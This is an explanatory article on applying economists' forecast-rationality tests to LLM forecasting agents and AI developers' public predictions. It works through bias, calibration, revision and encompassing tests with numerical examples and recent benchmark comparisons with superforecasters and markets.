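# Testing AI forecasters and AI developers' predictions for bias and inefficiency

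## What would make an AI forecaster or an AI company's prediction rational?

Economists use a standard called forecast rationality to judge people and institutions that make repeated predictions. A rational forecaster may make frequent and even large errors, but no one could have predicted those errors from the information available at the time. Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz set out the best-known test in 1969, and economists have since applied such tests to central banks and professional forecasters.

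The same tests apply to two newer sources of forecasts. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce probabilities for elections, wars and interest rates. The companies that build them also publish predictions of what AI will do and by when.

### An agent and a chief executive

A forecasting agent is an LLM system that searches for information and produces probabilities or numerical predictions about future events. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe its work as a loop in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. The system starts with a question and some information, takes an action such as a web search, adds the result to its information, and repeats until it issues a forecast.

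The forecasting platform Metaculus entered one such agent in its spring 2026 tournament for bots. A typical question was whether OpenAI would file for a share listing before 15 March 2026. The agent's software gathers news through a service called AskNews and passes a summary to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model, along with the question, the rules for settling it and the date. The prompt requires the model to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. It also states that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. The last line of the answer is a probability between 0 and 100%.

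A developer prediction is a public statement by an AI company or its leaders that something will happen by a stated time. A well-known example comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). On 10 March 2025, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, described a world in which AI writes 90 percent of the code and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which puts the deadline at 10 September 2025. He gave no probability and did not specify whose code counts, so anyone scoring the prediction must first settle both points. In the same conversation, he expressed "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence that models would match Nobel laureates across many fields within two to four years.

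### Errors, revisions and what the forecaster knew

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. On a yes-or-no question, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a forecast of 70% leaves an error of either +0.3 or −0.7. Because the error can never be zero, a single error reveals little. Over a hundred such forecasts, the errors cancel exactly if seventy of the events happen. If only sixty happen, the average error is −0.10, and the minus sign means the forecasts were too high.

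A forecaster is unbiased if its errors average zero. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) tests a central bank's forecasts for bias at each horizon separately, because errors at different horizons may be correlated.

When a prediction has a deadline, the same excess of optimism can produce a negative or a positive error, depending on whether we measure the amount or the date. Suppose a company predicted that AI would write 90% of the relevant code by a certain day, and AI wrote 60% on that day. The error is −30 percentage points. If AI reached 90% four months after the deadline, the error in the date is +4 months.

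A revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same outcome. Revisions matter most when the outcome is far off. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post of July 2026, describes asking an agent from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. After five minutes and 212 sources, the agent gave a probability of 7%. Nobody can compute the error of that forecast before 2040, but anyone who repeats the question every month will soon have a series of revisions to examine.

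The information set is what the forecaster knew, or could have looked up, before making the forecast. Whether a forecast counts as rational depends on how broadly one defines this set. If an agent's search missed an important article, its forecast may make good use of the pages it retrieved but poor use of everything on the web. Company leaders also see unreleased models and internal test results, so outsiders can check only whether a leader's errors were predictable from public information. A leader who fails that check has neglected something everybody could see, but passing it doesn't show how well the leader used the private results. Agents can also have too much information, when training data or search gives a model access to information from after the supposed forecast date. Researchers call this leakage.

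A forecaster is efficient if nothing in the information set predicts the errors or the revisions. The reason for demanding this is practical. Suppose an agent's probabilities run ten points too high whenever its news summary mentions an unnamed insider. The agent has the summary in front of it. Taking ten points off those forecasts would cost nothing and would make them better, so an agent that leaves the pattern in place has wasted information it already had. In symbols, a rational forecaster satisfies

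E[outcome − forecast | information] = 0

where E stands for the average over all the ways things could turn out, and the bar means "given". The equation follows in one step from what a rational forecast is, namely the average outcome given the information. (For an event that counts as 1 or 0, this average is simply the probability.) Subtract the forecast from that average and nothing remains. The definition assumes that the forecaster is aiming at the average and has no reason to prefer missing on one side.

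The same reasoning applies to revisions. Suppose an agent puts the chance of OpenAI's filing at 40%, and a newspaper report is due next week. There is a 25% chance that the report will be encouraging and the forecast will rise to 70%; otherwise the forecast will fall to 30%. The average of next week's possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40, which matches today's forecast. If the average were 50, the agent should already be forecasting 50%. Statisticians call this rule the martingale property. It allows large revisions, but not revisions that are predictable on average. The rule also assumes that the forecaster forgets nothing, but an agent that starts a fresh search every week may fail to find an article it used the week before.

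### Why an accurate forecaster can still be irrational

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A rational forecaster can be less accurate than an irrational one, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 questions, and the events in 20 of them happen. One forecaster knows only this base rate and answers 20% every time. Another follows the news and picks out 20 likely events, of which 16 happen, along with 4 of the other 80. This forecaster gives each of the likely events a 90% chance and each of the others 15%, which is ten percentage points too high for both groups.

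| Forecaster | Probabilities | Average error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 20% on all 100 questions | 0 | 0.16 |
| Informed but biased | 90% on 20 questions, 15% on 80 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| Informed, after subtracting ten points | 80% on 20 questions, 5% on 80 | 0 | 0.07 |

The base-rate forecaster passes a test for bias and never makes a predictable revision, but its forecasts are useless for deciding which events to prepare for. The informed forecaster fails the test for bias but is twice as accurate. Its bias is still worth finding because it is easy to correct, and subtracting a constant from the forecasts lowers the score from 0.08 to 0.07.

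Rationality requires more than forecasting the base rate, which is efficient only relative to an information set that contains no news. Once the news is included, the base-rate forecaster's errors become easy to predict, because they are mostly positive on the 20 likely events and mostly negative on the rest. Simple tests miss this because they compare the errors with very few pieces of information.

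A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. This is a stricter condition than zero average error. For example, a forecaster might say 90% on fifty questions, of which 80% come true, and 10% on another fifty, of which 20% come true. The errors cancel, so the forecaster is unbiased, but the probabilities are too extreme at both ends. Calibration requires the average error to be zero at each stated probability, and efficiency requires it to be zero given everything the forecaster knew. Mincer and Zarnowitz's regression of outcomes on forecasts tests for such failures. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, since always forecasting the base rate also achieves it. Xu and colleagues describe the goal as sharp forecasts, meaning probabilities close to 0% or 100%, subject to calibration. The Brier score rewards both calibration and sharpness,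 so the score alone doesn't show which one a forecaster lacks.

### How accurate AI forecasters are in late 2026

On ordinary questions about world events, the best agents now forecast about as well as the best people. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs every two weeks on 500 yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Half come from data series and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that LLMs had overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, still led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model.

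That lead had mostly disappeared by July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value against equal accuracy was 0.41, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. However, the human scores date from 2024, and the institute uses statistical extrapolation to cover the two years since. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals, and that they hardly updated their forecasts. The objection is fair, so the July result shows parity with a weaker human effort than the best available.

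Market prices are harder to beat. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the ForecastBench results as of 11 August 2026 and compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

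One comparison in the same analysis bears on rationality as well as accuracy. It uses ForecastBench's scale, on which, Epoch AI explains, an uninformed guess scores 50% and perfect forecasts score 100%. On market questions, the benchmark's basic models, which have no search tools, scored 51.5 without a market price and 68.1 with a ten-day-old price in the prompt. Copying that price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. A forecaster who uses a price efficiently should on average do at least as well as the price, so these models made inefficient use of the price they were given. The comparison is related to a formal efficiency test but is not one, and it covers basic models, not the leading agents.

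Metaculus provides a more recent human benchmark. Each season, its Pro Forecasters, a selected group of top performers, answer the same questions as the bots. In the latest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), the team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the ten Pros, a gap not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, trailing the Pros by 12.08 points. When people and bots competed individually, Pros took the top four places.

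De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted AI agents in five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup on 22 August, before the summer season had ended. Bots in the Cup compete against anyone who enters. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters such agents.

These results all come from mixed sets of questions, and forecasts about AI may be an exception. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that both have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. That summer, they had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2026, and AI then solved one. One such surprise is weak evidence of bias, because about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Errors in the same direction year after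 year would be bias as defined above. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is a problem.

For AI policy, the direction of forecast errors matters as much as their size. Laws, safety tests and export controls take months or years to prepare, and officials have to start from an estimate of when a capability will arrive. If the estimated date is too late, the safeguards arrive after the danger. If it is too early, governments spend money and lose credibility over threats that have not appeared, and people may be less willing to listen to their next warning. Officials can correct for a source's errors if they know which way it usually errs and by how much, but a leaderboard ranking doesn't give them that information.

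## How do outcomes reveal bias and inefficiency?

Once outcomes are known, anyone can test a forecaster's rationality with ordinary statistics. An analyst picks something the forecaster knew at the time and checks whether it is related to the forecast errors. If the forecaster is efficient, there should be no relation. The usual tool is a regression, which fits the straight line that minimises the sum of squared vertical distances between the line and the data points. Economists mostly use four tests of this kind.

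| Test | Equation | Null hypothesis | Meaning of the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | error = δ | δ = 0 | δ below 0: forecasts too high; above 0: too low |
| Mincer–Zarnowitz | outcome = α + β × forecast | α = 0 and β = 1 | β below 1: forecasts too extreme; above 1: too timid |
| Coibion–Gorodnichenko | error = a + b × revision | b = 0 | b above 0: underreaction; below 0: overreaction |
| Encompassing | outcome = α + β₁ × forecast + β₂ × rival forecast | β₂ = 0 | β₂ above 0: the rival adds information |

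The null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject. Every equation also has a random remainder, which the table omits.

### The mean-error test

Suppose two forecasting agents, A and B, answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. They sort the questions into the same three groups but assign different probabilities to two of the groups.

| Questions | Events that happen | Observed rate | Agent A's forecast | Agent B's forecast |
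|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Both agents' forecasts average 0.50. Forty of the 100 events happen, so both have an average error of −0.10. To judge whether bad luck could explain this, divide the average error by its standard error:

t = average error ÷ (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of questions. For agent A, s is 0.41, the standard error is 0.041 and t is about −2.4. An unbiased forecaster would get a value beyond ±2 about one time in twenty, so the test rejects the hypothesis that A is unbiased. This calculation assumes the 100 questions are independent, which they may well not be.

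Testing the average error misses biases that cancel out. Eunkyu Seong and Seojeong Lee show this in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* The bank's forecasts for three quarters ahead had an average error of −0.30 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.52). They then split the forecasts by whether inflation was above or below the bank's target when the forecasts were made. The forecasts were too high on average when inflation was below the target and too low when it was above, and both biases were statistically significant. The bank knew which side of the target inflation was on, so it could have predicted the direction of its errors.

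### The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed plotting each outcome against its forecast. Perfect forecasts would all lie on the diagonal. Real ones scatter around it, and the test compares the diagonal with the line that best fits the scatter:

outcome = α + β × forecast + remainder

A rational forecaster has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1, and the test examines both conditions together.

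Agent A's observed rates are exactly 0.10 below its forecasts in all three groups, so its slope is 1 and its intercept is −0.10. Agent B's forecasts rise by 0.90 from the lowest group to the highest, but the observed rate rises by only 0.60, so its slope is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. A fitted line passes through the average forecast and the average observed rate, which are 0.50 and 0.40 for B, so B's intercept is 0.40 − 0.67 × 0.50 = 0.07. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, because B's probabilities are further apart than the events justify. A slope above 1 would mean that they were too close together.

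B's intercept is positive even though its forecasts are too high on average. The intercept is the fitted outcome for a forecast of zero, and it equals the average error only when the slope is 1. In general, the average error is α + (β − 1) × the average forecast. For B, this is 0.07 − 0.33 × 0.50 ≈ −0.10.

The joint test and the mean-error test can each detect a problem that the other misses. For agent A, the standard joint test gives an F-statistic of 2.9 and a p-value of about 0.06, so it narrowly misses the bias that the mean-error test detected. It has less power here because it also allows for a wrong slope, which A does not have. For the Bank of Korea's four-quarter inflation forecasts, the average error was only 0.13 points (p = 0.76), but Seong and Lee estimate a slope of 0.42 and an intercept of 1.56, and the joint test rejects rationality at any usual threshold. On the fitted line,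 a forecast of 3.5% inflation corresponds to an average outcome of about 3.0%, and a forecast of 1.5% to about 2.2%.

The forecast belongs on the right-hand side of the equation, where Mincer and Zarnowitz put it because it is available first. Regressing forecasts on outcomes instead, or sorting the questions by outcome, makes good forecasters look bad. Suppose an agent answers the same 100 questions with probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70, which exactly match the observed rates. Its average probability for the 40 events that happened is 0.58. A critic who examines only those events will find it 42 percentage points too low, although no adjustment based on the agent's own probabilities would have improved its score. Lists of developments that forecasters failed to foresee and lists of failed predictions have the same defect. Measuring bias requires all the forecasts of a given kind, however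 they turned out.

### Correcting forecasts with the fitted line

A failed Mincer–Zarnowitz test comes with its own remedy, because the fitted line converts each forecast into a better one:

corrected forecast = α + β × forecast

The correction subtracts 0.10 from each of agent A's forecasts. It changes agent B's forecasts of 0.05 to 0.10, 0.50 to 0.40 and 0.95 to 0.70. The two agents' corrected forecasts are identical, so B was as good as A at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and only its calibration was worse.

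Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the average squared error (the Brier score, for yes-or-no questions) into three parts, which show how much a correction can reduce that error.

average squared error = (average error)² + (1 − β)² × variance of the forecasts + residual

Agent A's score of 0.178 consists of 0.010 from bias, nothing from the slope and a residual of 0.168. Agent B's score of 0.196 consists of 0.010 from bias, 0.018 from the slope and the same residual. Adjusting the forecasts with the line removes the bias and slope parts, but only better information, or better use of it, can reduce the residual.

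The share of error that can be removed varies widely. In one set of forecasts of American consumer spending from 1953 to 1963, the average forecast was $287.6 billion, the average outcome was $296.4 billion, and bias made up 76% of the squared error. In most of the series Mincer and Zarnowitz examined, the residual was the largest part of the squared error.

These gains are measured on the same data used to fit the line, so they overstate how much it would improve new forecasts. A correction helps with new questions only if the forecaster keeps making the same kinds of errors, and a model update may suddenly change them. A straight line can also produce impossible probabilities near the ends of the scale. For example, agent A's correction would turn a forecast of 0.05 into −0.05. Forecasters often prefer Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant, so the corrected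 forecast always stays between 0 and 1.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an agent that combines ten runs per question, compares the two methods on questions from ForecastBench. The uncorrected average of the runs had a Brier score of 0.1140. Correcting it with a straight line fitted on the other questions in the set lowered the score to 0.1119, and fitting the line on a different benchmark lowered it to 0.1125. Platt scaling with a constant of √3, taken from earlier research, lowered it to 0.1076. That constant moves forecasts away from 50%, turning 70% into 81%, so the lower score means this agent's raw probabilities were too close to 50%, unlike agent B's.

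### The Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression

Suppose an agent's probability has just risen from 40% to 55% on the strength of a news report. The new forecast may still be too low if the report justified a larger move, or too high if it justified a smaller one. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko developed a test for this in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015). It regresses the error of the new forecast on the revision that led to it:

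outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + remainder

For a rational forecaster, b is zero because the new forecast already uses any useful information in the revision. If b is positive, outcomes tend to be above the new forecast after an upward revision, so the forecaster should have revised further. If b is negative, the forecaster revised too far.

The size of b has a simple interpretation. Let F₀ be the old forecast, F₁ the new one and R the rational forecast given the news. Suppose the forecaster closes a share k of the gap between F₀ and R. Then

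revision = F₁ − F₀ = k(R − F₀)

The forecaster leaves the rest of the gap open, and the outcome differs from R only by a surprise that nobody could have predicted:

error = outcome − F₁ = (1 − k)(R − F₀) + surprise

The first equation implies that R − F₀ equals the revision divided by k. Substituting this into the second gives

error = ((1 − k)/k) × revision + surprise

so b = (1 − k)/k. If the news report justified 70%, the agent that moved from 40% to 55% closed half the gap. It revised by 15 points and left 15 to go, and with k = 0.5 the slope is 1. An agent that closes 80% of each gap has a slope of 0.25. One that jumps to 85% has overshot, with k = 1.5 and a slope of −0.33. Random noise in an agent's probabilities can also push the slope below zero, a problem that needs separate treatment.

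Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026, *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*) ran this regression on a language model's forecasts of numerical series and found slopes between −0.46 and −0.26. But most of the evidence comes from surveys of professional economists, where the result depends on whether the test uses individual forecasts or their average.

### Why an average can underreact when its members overreact

In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) applied the test to 22 series of American forecasts covering growth, prices, unemployment and interest rates. With the average forecast, the slope was positive in 17 series and significantly so in nine, at the 5% level. With individual forecasts, it was negative in 14 and significantly so in eight. For nominal GDP, the slope was 0.56 for the average and −0.22 for individuals.

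Both results can hold at once because forecasters see different things. For example, a quantity might rise by 10 units while each of many forecasters has only a private, noisy reading of the rise. If the readings are noisy enough, a rational forecaster raises its forecast by only half its reading. The noise cancels across the group, so the average reading is 10 and the average forecast rises by 5. That leaves an average error of 5 after an average revision of 5, which gives a slope of 1 even though every forecaster behaved rationally. A forecaster with access to all the readings would have moved the full 10, but each saw only its own.

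If each forecaster instead moves 60% of the way to its reading, it reacts 20% more than it should, so k = 1.2 and the individual slope is −0.17. The average forecast rises by 6 but is still 4 too low, so its slope is 0.67. A test on the average would therefore show underreaction even though every forecaster overreacts.

Bordalo and colleagues estimate that the real forecasters responded to news about 50% more strongly than was rational, although individuals underreacted when they forecast unemployment and short-term interest rates. Jeff Fuhrer, in research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, finds broader underreaction. In the surveys he studied, including one that Bordalo and colleagues used, individual respondents significantly underreact to new information. Because economists have not settled how people err, we can't draw firm expectations for AI systems from research on human forecasters.

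The distinction between individual and average forecasts also matters for AI, because many AI forecasts are averages of several runs. If each run searches separately and finds different articles, the average may underreact to the evidence even though every run uses what it found well. Analysts should therefore test single runs to learn how the model handles evidence, and test the average when deciding whether to rely on the published forecast.

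Pooling different forecasters in one regression can also mislead. Bordalo and colleagues point out that a persistently optimistic forecaster tends to receive bad news, revise downwards and still end up too high. Its revisions and errors are both negative, which looks like underreaction in pooled data even if the forecaster responds correctly to each piece of news. Giving each forecaster its own intercept removes most of this effect. When Bordalo and colleagues did so, the number of series with a negative individual slope rose from 14 to 16.

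### The encompassing test

A forecaster can pass all three tests and still miss information that someone else has. A forecast encompasses a rival if, as Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, define it, the best weighted combination of the two puts all the weight on the first. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, extend the idea to probabilities. The general form of the test is

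outcome = α + β₁ × forecast + β₂ × rival forecast + remainder

with the null hypothesis β₂ = 0. Under that hypothesis, adding the rival does not lower the average squared error. The alternative is usually β₂ > 0, because a forecast that deserves a negative weight would be an odd sort of rival.

Two restricted versions are also common. One forces the weights to sum to 1, and the other fixes β₁ at 1, which means regressing the forecaster's errors on the rival's forecasts. Clements and Harvey show that the three versions can give different results when forecasters use their own information inefficiently. The general form is the safest because we can't assume that an AI agent is efficient.

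Finding out which forecaster is more accurate cannot replace this test. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares language models with prices on the prediction market Manifold, taking each price on the date when the model's training data ended. The models' Brier scores were 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's, which means the models were much less accurate. That doesn't show whether a trader who saw both forecasts should have ignored the model's, because a less accurate forecaster can still have noticed something that the market missed.

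*AIA Forecaster* comes close to a formal answer by regressing outcomes on its agent's forecast and the market price, with weights that could not be negative and had to sum to 1. On the MarketLiquid benchmark, the price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.111 against the agent's 0.126, but the agent still received a weight of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. If the agent forecast 80% and the market price was 50%, the best combination was about 60%. On questions left out of the fitting, the combination scored 0.106, better than either forecast alone. On ForecastBench's market questions, the agent scored better than the price and received a weight of 0.87. The interval for the price's weight of 0.14 extended to zero, so the data do not show that the price added anything.

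The reason for the MarketLiquid result is somewhat uncertain because the weights are restricted. If market prices are slightly too extreme, mixing in a less extreme forecast improves them even when that forecast adds no new information. A regression with a free slope and intercept would separate this correction from the effect of new information. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also finds that a mixture of market probabilities and LLM forecasts predicts better, in its case on markets about which words people will use.

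A positive weight on the market price is evidence of inefficiency only if the agent had the price in its prompt. If its developers withheld the price, the weight shows only that traders knew things the agent did not.

### How many independent errors are there?

Every conclusion so far depends on a standard error, and the textbook formula is often wrong for forecasts. Errors in yes-or-no forecasts are far from the bell curve, and Harvey and colleagues warn that the plain regression test for encompassing is unreliable when errors don't follow that curve. The errors also vary more for events near 50% than for near-certain ones. Robust standard errors, which most statistical software computes, deal with the second problem by allowing for unequal variances.

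Dependence between questions does more damage. Suppose ten of agent A's questions concern scores on different AI benchmarks, and one unexpectedly weak model release settles them all. The agent has then had one piece of bad luck and recorded it ten times. If questions come in groups of m and any two errors in a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

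With ten groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.8. The standard error rises from 0.041 to 0.069, and agent A's t-statistic falls from −2.4 to about −1.5, which is no longer significant. The 100 questions provide as much information about bias as 36 independent ones.

Clustered standard errors make this adjustment without needing a value for ρ. The usual formula squares each error's deviation from the average and adds up the squares. The clustered formula adds up the deviations within each group and then squares the totals, which gives a larger result when deviations in a group have the same sign. The analyst must decide in advance which questions belong together, and the method becomes unreliable when there are only a few groups.

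Different forecasters' errors can share causes too. Bordalo and colleagues cluster individual forecasts by forecaster and by date, because each economist has lasting habits and a recession surprises all of them at once. Likewise, all 274 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament are scored on the same events, so adding bots makes it easier to compare one bot with another but adds little evidence about whether bots in general are too optimistic.

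Overlapping horizons cause a similar problem over time. If an agent forecasts inflation over the coming year every quarter, two successive forecasts share three of their four quarters, so an oil shock can spoil four forecasts in a row. If the quarterly surprises are independent and equally large, errors one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. The variance of the average error is then four times what the simple formula implies, so 40 quarterly forecasts carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

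The standard remedy is a Newey–West standard error, which Bordalo and colleagues use, as do Seong and Lee. It estimates the correlations between each error and earlier ones and adds them to the variance, giving less weight to longer gaps. Because of those weights, it can correct too little. In the inflation example, with three lags, it would multiply the variance by 2.75 when the true factor is 4. If an agent forecasts the same yes-or-no question every week until the question closes, the simplest solution is to treat those forecasts as one group, because their errors all depend on the same outcome.

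Dependence between errors is worst for developers' predictions. A chief executive's forecasts about coding, scientific research and office work all depend on how fast AI improves, so they are likely to be right or wrong together. If there are twelve such predictions and the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the formula gives the equivalent of 1.2 independent errors.

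## How can forecasts be tested before the outcome is known?

Tests that use outcomes have to wait for them, and the forecasts that matter most for AI policy often concern events years away. If an agent gives a 30% chance that AI will do most scientific research by 2036, its error may stay unknown for a decade, and by then nobody will be using that agent. Testing it on old questions is only a partial solution. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) points out that such backtests are hard to trust when nobody outside the company that built a model knows what its training data contained. Some kinds of question also have no past counterparts, as was the case for questions about pandemics before 2020.

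Before the outcome is known, an analyst can check whether a forecaster's revisions to its forecast of an event are predictable, and whether the probabilities it gives on a single day to logically related events are consistent with one another. A rational forecaster's revisions are unpredictable and its probabilities are consistent.

### Why rational revisions are unpredictable

Let Y be the outcome, F₁ today's forecast and F₂ next week's. A rational forecast is the average outcome given what the forecaster knows, so

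F₁ = E[Y | today's information] and F₂ = E[Y | next week's information]

Next week's information contains everything known today plus whatever arrives in between. Today's average of next week's forecast is therefore an average taken in two stages, first over the outcomes that remain possible next week and then over the news that might arrive. Averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging all at once:

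E[F₂ | today's information] = E[Y | today's information] = F₁

This is the martingale property, which the earlier example of the newspaper report illustrated with numbers.

It follows that nothing the forecaster knows today can predict the revision. If g is any number that the forecaster could have worked out today, then

E[g × (F₂ − F₁)] = 0

Each choice of g gives a different test. Setting g to 1 tests for drift, meaning revisions that tend to go in one direction. The Nordhaus test sets g to the previous revision, and the movement test sets it to the distance of today's probability from 50%. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies the idea to language models and sets g to today's probability.

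The property holds for probabilities but not for log-odds, the scale that Platt scaling uses. Suppose an 80% forecast has a two-in-three chance of rising to 95% and will otherwise fall to 50%. The average is still 80%, as the property requires, but the log-odds rise from 1.39 to an average of 1.96. An analyst who ran these tests on log-odds would therefore find bias in an unbiased forecast.

All these tests compare a forecaster with its own earlier views, so they only detect bad reactions to news it noticed. As Augenblick and Rabin (2019) point out in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a forecaster that never notices a piece of news still passes, because its forecasts are rational given what it did notice.

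### The Nordhaus test

The economist William Nordhaus proposed testing whether past revisions predict later ones. The regression is

new revision = c + λ × previous revision + remainder

and for a rational forecaster both c and λ are zero. A positive λ means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, which economists call forecast smoothing. A negative λ means that they tend to reverse.

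An agent that underreacts produces a positive slope. Take the agent that moved from 40% to 55% when the news justified 70%. If no further news arrives and it again closes half the remaining gap, it moves to 62.5% the following week. Its revisions are 15 points and then 7.5, so each is half the one before. In general, if a forecaster closes a share k of the gap every time,

new revision = (1 − k) × previous revision + k × fresh news

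so λ = 1 − k. This agent has a slope of 0.5, and one that overshoots by 20% every time has a slope of −0.2. The Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression would detect the same fault, but only after the outcome was known.

A year of weekly forecasts of one question provides roughly one independent error, but it also provides 51 revisions, which cover separate weeks and are uncorrelated if the forecaster is rational. Nordhaus (1985), in the working-paper version of *Forecasting Efficiency*, argued that studying successive forecasts of one event can for some purposes give a more powerful test than studying forecasts of different events. An analyst should still cluster the standard errors by date, because one piece of news can move many forecasts at once.

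Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. These forecasters changed their minds too slowly, so anyone who saw the latest revision could have guessed the direction of the next.

Later studies found less agreement. *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011) collected published estimates of λ. The average slope was 0.40 for the US Department of Agriculture's forecasts of the corn harvest and −0.41 for a British institute's forecasts of economic growth. Studies of Consensus Economics, a large international survey, gave an average slope of 0.31 for pooled growth forecasts and 0.09 for individual panellists' forecasts. So pooling can create smoothing here too, just as an average forecast can underreact when the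 individual forecasters do not.

A negative slope is hard to interpret because random noise also causes one. If a forecast is two points too high one week by accident, it is revised by +2 and then by −2 when the error disappears. Franses and colleagues show that forecasts consisting only of independent noise have a slope of −0.5. They also show that different mixtures of habits can lead to the same slope, so one can't tell from the slope alone what the forecaster is doing wrong.

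Both effects seem to appear in forecasts on Metaculus. The blogger Scott Alexander noticed a forecast that fell almost every day and wondered whether the site was slow to reflect news, since its published figure combines old predictions with new ones. In reply, the blog post *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* presents correlations between one day's change and the next in the public median forecast for about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Most of the correlations were negative, meaning that a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next.

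The post attributes the negative correlation to noise, which fits the pattern, because the correlation was concentrated in questions with few predictions. In the questions with the most predictions, the correlation between one day's change and the next was slightly positive, at perhaps 0.1, and between changes two days apart it was about zero or slightly negative. The 0.1 figure was read by eye from a chart and has no standard error, and the blogger was not fully convinced that the effect existed. If it does, a rise of five points yesterday implies a further rise of about half a point today, which is too small to matter to anyone using the forecast. A steady fall in a forecast also doesn't prove slow updating, because the chance that something will happen before a deadline shrinks as the deadline approaches.

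### The movement test

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin start instead from the idea that people who change their minds a lot should be learning a lot, and so should end up more certain than they began. Someone whose forecast swings between 30% and 70% for a year without becoming more certain is probably reacting to things they should ignore.

To turn this into a test, they measure two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. The reduction in uncertainty is its value at the start minus its value at the end. For a rational forecaster, the two quantities are equal on average:

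average movement = average reduction in uncertainty

The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from p to q, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left-hand side is movement minus reduction for a single step. On the right, 2p − 1 is already known when the forecaster says p, and p − q averages zero by the martingale property, so the product averages zero. Adding up the steps gives the result for a path of any length. The right-hand side is positive when a probability above 50% falls or one below 50% rises, so excess movement means that forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%.

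Two invented paths show how the measures work.

| Path | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 in ten equal steps | 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 |

The first forecaster's predictions moved, but its uncertainty did not fall. The second became certain, but its movement was only a tenth of its reduction in uncertainty. It seems to have had good evidence for the answer early and adjusted its forecasts too slowly.

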